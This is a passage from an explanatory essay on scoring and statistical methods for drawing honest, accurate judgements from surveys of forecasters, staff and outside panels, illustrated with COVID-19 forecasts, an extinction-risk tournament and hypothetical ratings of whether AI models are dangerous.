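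In a test of the method, 1,284 online participants made short-term forecasts about subjects such as the weather and oil prices. One group knew it would be scored against the outcomes, another knew it would be scored against superforecasters' forecasts, and a third knew it would not be scored. Compared with the median participant in the unscored group, the median participant was 0.19 standard deviations more accurate in the group scored against outcomes and 0.18 more accurate in the group scored against superforecasters. On a stricter measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, scoring against outcomes worked slightly better.

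This is good evidence that the method can make people try harder, but weaker evidence for using it between two groups of equals. Lehmann points out that participants had reason to think superforecasters knew much more than they did, so aiming for the experts' answer was close to aiming for the truth.

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues tried it with two teams of experienced forecasters, who estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their pooled median for total deaths was too low in both years. It was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by 29 September. The teams could still have been right about which policies worked best, since that is a different question. But at least half of the forecasters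 estimated about a third of the 2021 deaths or fewer, and matching the other team could not have corrected that.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. People have a particular reason to do this when they know something the other team doesn't. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team, someone else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

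That reply doesn't work for a developer's unpublished tests, because no outsider has seen them. Suppose such a test leads an employee to think there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous, and she expects the outside panel's median to be 10%. She earns most by reporting 10%. Pairing staff with outsiders would therefore discourage staff from reporting the information that makes them worth surveying. Pairing two teams with the same access would be safer.

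### Predicting other people's extinction forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog article *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers otherwise relied mostly on people with good track records to give their honest impressions.

Participants who predicted the others' forecasts well gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of extinction from all causes by 2100:

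| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that people who can predict others' views plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. If so, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

A simpler explanation may be that participants just assume everyone else agrees with them. If the median estimate is 1%, a participant whose own estimate is 0.4% would then miss the median by 0.6 percentage points, and one whose estimate is 30% would miss it by 29. The first would look much better at predicting others, although neither had considered what others think. Because most estimates were low, and an estimate can be much further above 1% than below it, the pattern in the table could appear even if the high estimates were right. People strongly worried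 about AI did overestimate how worried the others were, which fits this explanation.

Comparing participants whose own estimates matched would help separate the two explanations. If those who predicted others' answers well were also more accurate on the questions that have since resolved, the measure would reflect some skill.

### Latent class models

Statisticians can also estimate how often several judges are wrong from how often they agree with each other. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a well-known method in 1979, using anaesthetists' ratings of whether patients were fit for an operation. Statisticians call the unobserved truth, such as whether each patient was fit or each AI model is dangerous, the "latent class".

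In the simplest version, each judge has a fixed chance *p* of being right about any model. If their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

This can be rearranged as:

2 × chance of agreement − 1 = (2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

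Three judges give three equations of this kind, which is enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose a staff survey, an outside panel and a team of testers each rate many models as dangerous or safe. Staff agree with the panel on 74% of models and with the testers on 62%, and the panel agrees with the testers on 66%. For the staff:

(2*p* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36

So 2*p* − 1 is 0.6, and the staff are right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for the panel and 70% for the testers, although nobody knows which models are dangerous.

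But the square root of 0.36 can also be −0.6. Accuracies of 20%, 10% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the statistician has to assume that the judges are usually right, which is itself in doubt for judgements about extinction.

Dawid and Skene's full method estimates how often each judge misses dangers and how often each raises false alarms. With three judges, that makes six error rates, plus the share of models that are dangerous. The eight possible patterns of answers provide only seven independent figures, which are all needed to estimate these seven unknowns, so none are left to check the assumptions. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two judges are enough if they rate two groups of cases, the condition is more common in one group than in the other, and each judge's error rates are the same in both. Old and new AI models could form the two groups, but staff have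 had more time to learn the faults of the old ones, so their error rates may differ between the groups.

The requirement that errors be independent causes the most trouble. Suppose all three judges are right 80% of the time, but the staff and the panel always give the same answer because they read the same test results. Both agree with the testers on 68% of models. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for the staff and the panel and 68% for the testers, the only independent judges, although all three are equally accurate.

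More complex models allow for related errors, but they require more judges or an assumption about which judges make the same mistakes. In 2004 Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that different assumptions can fit the same data almost equally well and still give different error rates. All these models require many cases, so they don't work for a single question about extinction.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

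Suppose staff, outside experts and testers all use the same software to judge whether models are dangerous, and an unnoticed fault in it makes a dangerous model fail its capability tests. When asked whether the model has crossed the threshold, 95% answer "no". On average, respondents predicted that 90% would give that answer.

| Method | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | 95% say "no", against a prediction of 90% | "No" scores 0.05 and "yes" −0.69 |
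| Surprisingly popular rule | The same | Selects "no" |
| Reciprocal scoring | Each group's median probability of danger is 3% | A forecast of 3% gets the full reward |
| Latent class model | The groups agree on every model they tested | Estimates that all three are 100% accurate |

Every method supports the wrong answer, because the methods only compare answers and the fault changes everyone's answers together. If some employees found the fault and more than 10% said "yes", the surprisingly popular rule would select their answer, provided that the predictions stayed the same. But reciprocal scoring would penalise an employee who found the fault and raised her estimate to 80%.

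### AI surveys since 2025

No AI risk survey published since the start of 2025 appears to have scored its respondents or chosen its answers by any of these methods. The 2022 tournament remains the closest example. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers and concluded that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that respondents can't see how an answer affects their reward.

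Surveyors could still use the truth serum's extra question without paying anyone. Anthropic could ask employees whether a model is close to replacing a junior researcher, and how many of their colleagues will say yes. If more people said yes than employees had predicted, Anthropic could ask them what they had seen and have someone else try to reproduce it. The surprising answer would then prompt a test whose result would not depend on how many people had agreed.
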